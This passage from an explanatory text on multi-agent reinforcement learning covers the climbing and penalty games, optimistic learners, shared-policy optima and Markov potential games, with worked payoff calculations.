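When actions are continuous, researchers usually look for approximate equilibria. For payoffs that are concave in the joint actions of every group, Kapron and Samieefar place the search for a state that approximately withstands groups of up to a fixed size in PPAD, the complexity class that also contains the search for a randomised Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. But concavity alone does not guarantee that a strong equilibrium exists. The two households that each valued a unit spent on the park at 0.6 have linear, and therefore concave, payoffs, and their game has no strong equilibrium.

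### The climbing game

Agents often have no payoff table or central computer and must learn from the rewards they receive. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) study agents that share a reward and learn by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Some agents ignore their partners, while others learn the value of each joint action and track what their partners do.

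One of their test problems, the climbing game, is still in use. These are the payoffs from *QSIM* (2026), a paper on Q-learning for teams, with the actions relabelled so that matching choices lie on the diagonal:

| | **Second agent: a** | **Second agent: b** | **Second agent: c** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent: b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First agent: c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

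Both $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ are Nash equilibria, but only $(a,a)$ is strong. At $(b,b)$, the reward falls from 7 to −30 if one agent switches to $a$, but rises to 11 if both do.

A direct calculation shows why simple learners end up at $(b,b)$. Early on, both agents try actions at random, and these are the average rewards they observe:

| | **a** | **b** | **c** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |
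| **Second agent** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |

Both learn to prefer $c$, which gives them a reward of 5. *QSIM* describes this outcome as a local optimum, but the second agent can raise the reward to 6 by moving to $b$. If agents explore by picking a random action in some fraction of rounds, the second agent gains from this move once the fraction falls below 12%. Once it falls below about 8%, the first agent also moves to $b$, and the reward rises to 7.

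They are then stuck. With 5% exploration, both agents try $a$ together in only one round out of 3,600. When one agent tries $a$, its partner chooses $b$ 58 times as often as $a$, so the agent's estimate for $a$ is close to −30. If the partner chooses only between $a$ and $b$, $a$ is the agent's best choice only when the partner chooses $a$ more than 77% of the time.

Gradual joint changes don't help either. If both agents shift a probability $\delta$ from $b$ to $a$, the expected reward is

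$$7 - 74\delta + 78\delta^2.$$

This exceeds 7 only when $\delta$ is above 95%, so the agents would have to change almost completely before they saw any benefit.

An agent that learns the whole table but weights each joint value by how often its partner has chosen each action makes the same calculation, so it also stays at $b$. But if the pair updates together, as in the group round-robin, it compares nine joint actions and finds the value 11 at once.

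### Optimistic learners and ties

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this problem "relative overgeneralisation" and mentions an early response by Lauer and Riedmiller from 2000. Their agents remember the best reward that each action has produced, not the average. In the climbing game, the first agent would record 11 for $a$, 7 for $b$ and 6 for $c$, and the second 11, 7 and 5, so both would choose $a$.

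Optimism works here because the rewards are fixed. If $(b,b)$ paid 14 or 0 with equal probability, its average would still be 7, but both agents would remember 14 and choose $b$. Learning methods therefore have to avoid both underestimating and overestimating values. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses underestimation. In one of its test games, two agents with three actions each get 8 if both choose the first action and 0 otherwise, so the best action appears to be worth only 2.7 when the partner chooses at random. *QSIM* addresses overestimation.

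Optimistic agents can also fail when there are several optima. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Claus and Boutilier's penalty game as a test. With a penalty of 100, the shared payoffs are:

| | **Second agent: a** | **Second agent: b** | **Second agent: c** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: a** | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| **First agent: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First agent: c** | 10 | 0 | −100 |

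Agents that average their rewards against a random partner learn to choose $b$ and get 2, the lowest payoff at any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Optimistic agents remember 10 as the best payoff for both $a$ and $c$. If each breaks the tie by tossing its own coin, they incur the penalty half the time, and their average payoff is −45. Both $(a,c)$ and $(c,a)$ are strong equilibria, so the agents still need a convention for choosing between them, such as always using the first optimum on a shared list.

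### Teams that share one policy

Designers often train a single policy and give every agent a copy. Emmons and colleagues prove that a local optimum among such policies is a Nash equilibrium when the agents have a common payoff.

The proof requires that agents can shift a small amount of probability to any single action. Emmons and colleagues note that this is impossible with some common policies for continuous actions, such as those that draw actions from a bell curve. It may also be impossible to verify that training has reached a local optimum.

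They also ask when agents can do better by changing together in different ways. In one example, two robots want the same resource. Each robot privately has a high need, worth 6, or a low need, worth 4, with equal probability. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the robots' probabilities of being aggressive when their need is high. They are always cautious when it is low. Their expected total payoff is

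$$5 + \tfrac14(p_1 + p_2) - \tfrac32 p_1 p_2.$$

The best shared policy sets both probabilities to 1/6, for a payoff of about 5.04. The paper gives 4.28, which appears to be an arithmetic error. At 1/6, neither robot can change the payoff by adjusting its own probability alone. But if one raises its probability by $t$ and the other lowers its by $t$, the payoff rises by $1.5t^2$. If one robot is always aggressive when its need is high and the other never is, the payoff is 5.25.

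As noted earlier, small joint changes can improve any shared optimum that involves randomising, except in degenerate cases. This is because each agent at an equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it uses, so switching alone among them doesn't change the expected payoff. In the smallest group that can change the payoff by switching jointly among these actions, some joint switch must raise it, because the group's possible switches average out to no change. If each of the group's $s$ members shifts a small probability $\epsilon$ to its part of that switch, the expected payoff rises in proportion to $\epsilon^s$. Switches by only some of the members have no effect, so they can't cancel this gain.

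If no player randomises at the optimum, only large joint changes can improve it, again outside degenerate cases. Small changes also cannot improve the $(b,b)$ outcome in the climbing game, although that game is not symmetric.

Emmons and colleagues randomly generated 100 games of each type and size. For each game, they ran a standard optimisation algorithm and replicator dynamics ten times each and treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum. In games with random payoffs, a single run found that result about 92% of the time for two players with two actions and about 30% for five players with five actions. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs come from matching actions, the rate fell to 24% for one game size. The best of ten runs succeeded at least 87% of the time, so restarting from different points helps a lot. These rates only measure success among policies that all agents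 share, and giving agents different policies may do better.

In the coordination games, the best shared policy never involved randomising. In the random games it often did, and Emmons and colleagues tested how fragile those policies were. They changed each player's payoffs by a tiny amount, chosen to do the most harm, and let all players switch to their best replies at the same time. The average loss was between 56% and 90%, depending on the size of the game. The payoff of the two taxis that toss coins would likewise fall from an expected 1.5 to 1 if a tiny error made both slightly prefer the trip home.

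### Games with several states

In most reinforcement learning problems, actions also affect the next state. Each agent has a policy, which sets the probability of each action in every state. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that planning for a team is a single-agent problem if the agents share a reward and all of them observe the full state. A central planner can treat each joint action as one action and use standard methods to find the best joint policy, which is a strong equilibrium. The number of joint actions is again the difficulty, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly 9.8 million in every state.

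Agents can avoid this by each improving their own policy. The relevant games are Markov potential games, which extend exact potentials to policies. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected long-run reward when the agents use the policies $\pi$. There must be a function $\Phi$ such that, whenever agent $i$ alone changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\rho_i$,

$$V_i(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

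A shared reward is the simplest case, with $\Phi$ equal to every agent's $V_i$. The equation implies that $V_i$ and $\Phi$ have the same gradient with respect to agent $i$'s own policy. If every agent takes small steps along its own gradient, together they increase $\Phi$ without communicating.

Agents learning by policy gradient stop improving when no agent's gradient gives a direction of improvement. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If each agent stores a separate probability for every action in every state, and play can start in any state, a policy with no such direction is a best reply, so the stopping point is a Nash equilibrium. In practice, agents estimate their gradients from samples and use neural networks, so the guarantee is approximate at best.

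This argument does not show that the equilibrium is strong. The climbing game is a Markov potential game with a single state, and agents that start near $(b,b)$ reach a payoff of 7 and stay there. When agents have separate payoffs, even reaching the highest $\Phi$ may not produce a strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is also a one-state example, independent learners reach mutual defection, where $\Phi$ is highest.

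A game can also fail to be a Markov potential game even though each state, taken alone, has a potential. Suppose two players each show a coin and receive nothing. If the coins match, they move to a state where player 2 pays player 1 one unit. Otherwise, they move to a state where player 1 pays player 2 one unit. No action affects the immediate payoff in any state, so each state has a constant potential. But the whole game is matching pennies, which has no potential, and independent learners may keep cycling. A game with a shared reward is always a Markov potential game, because every agent has the same long-run objective.
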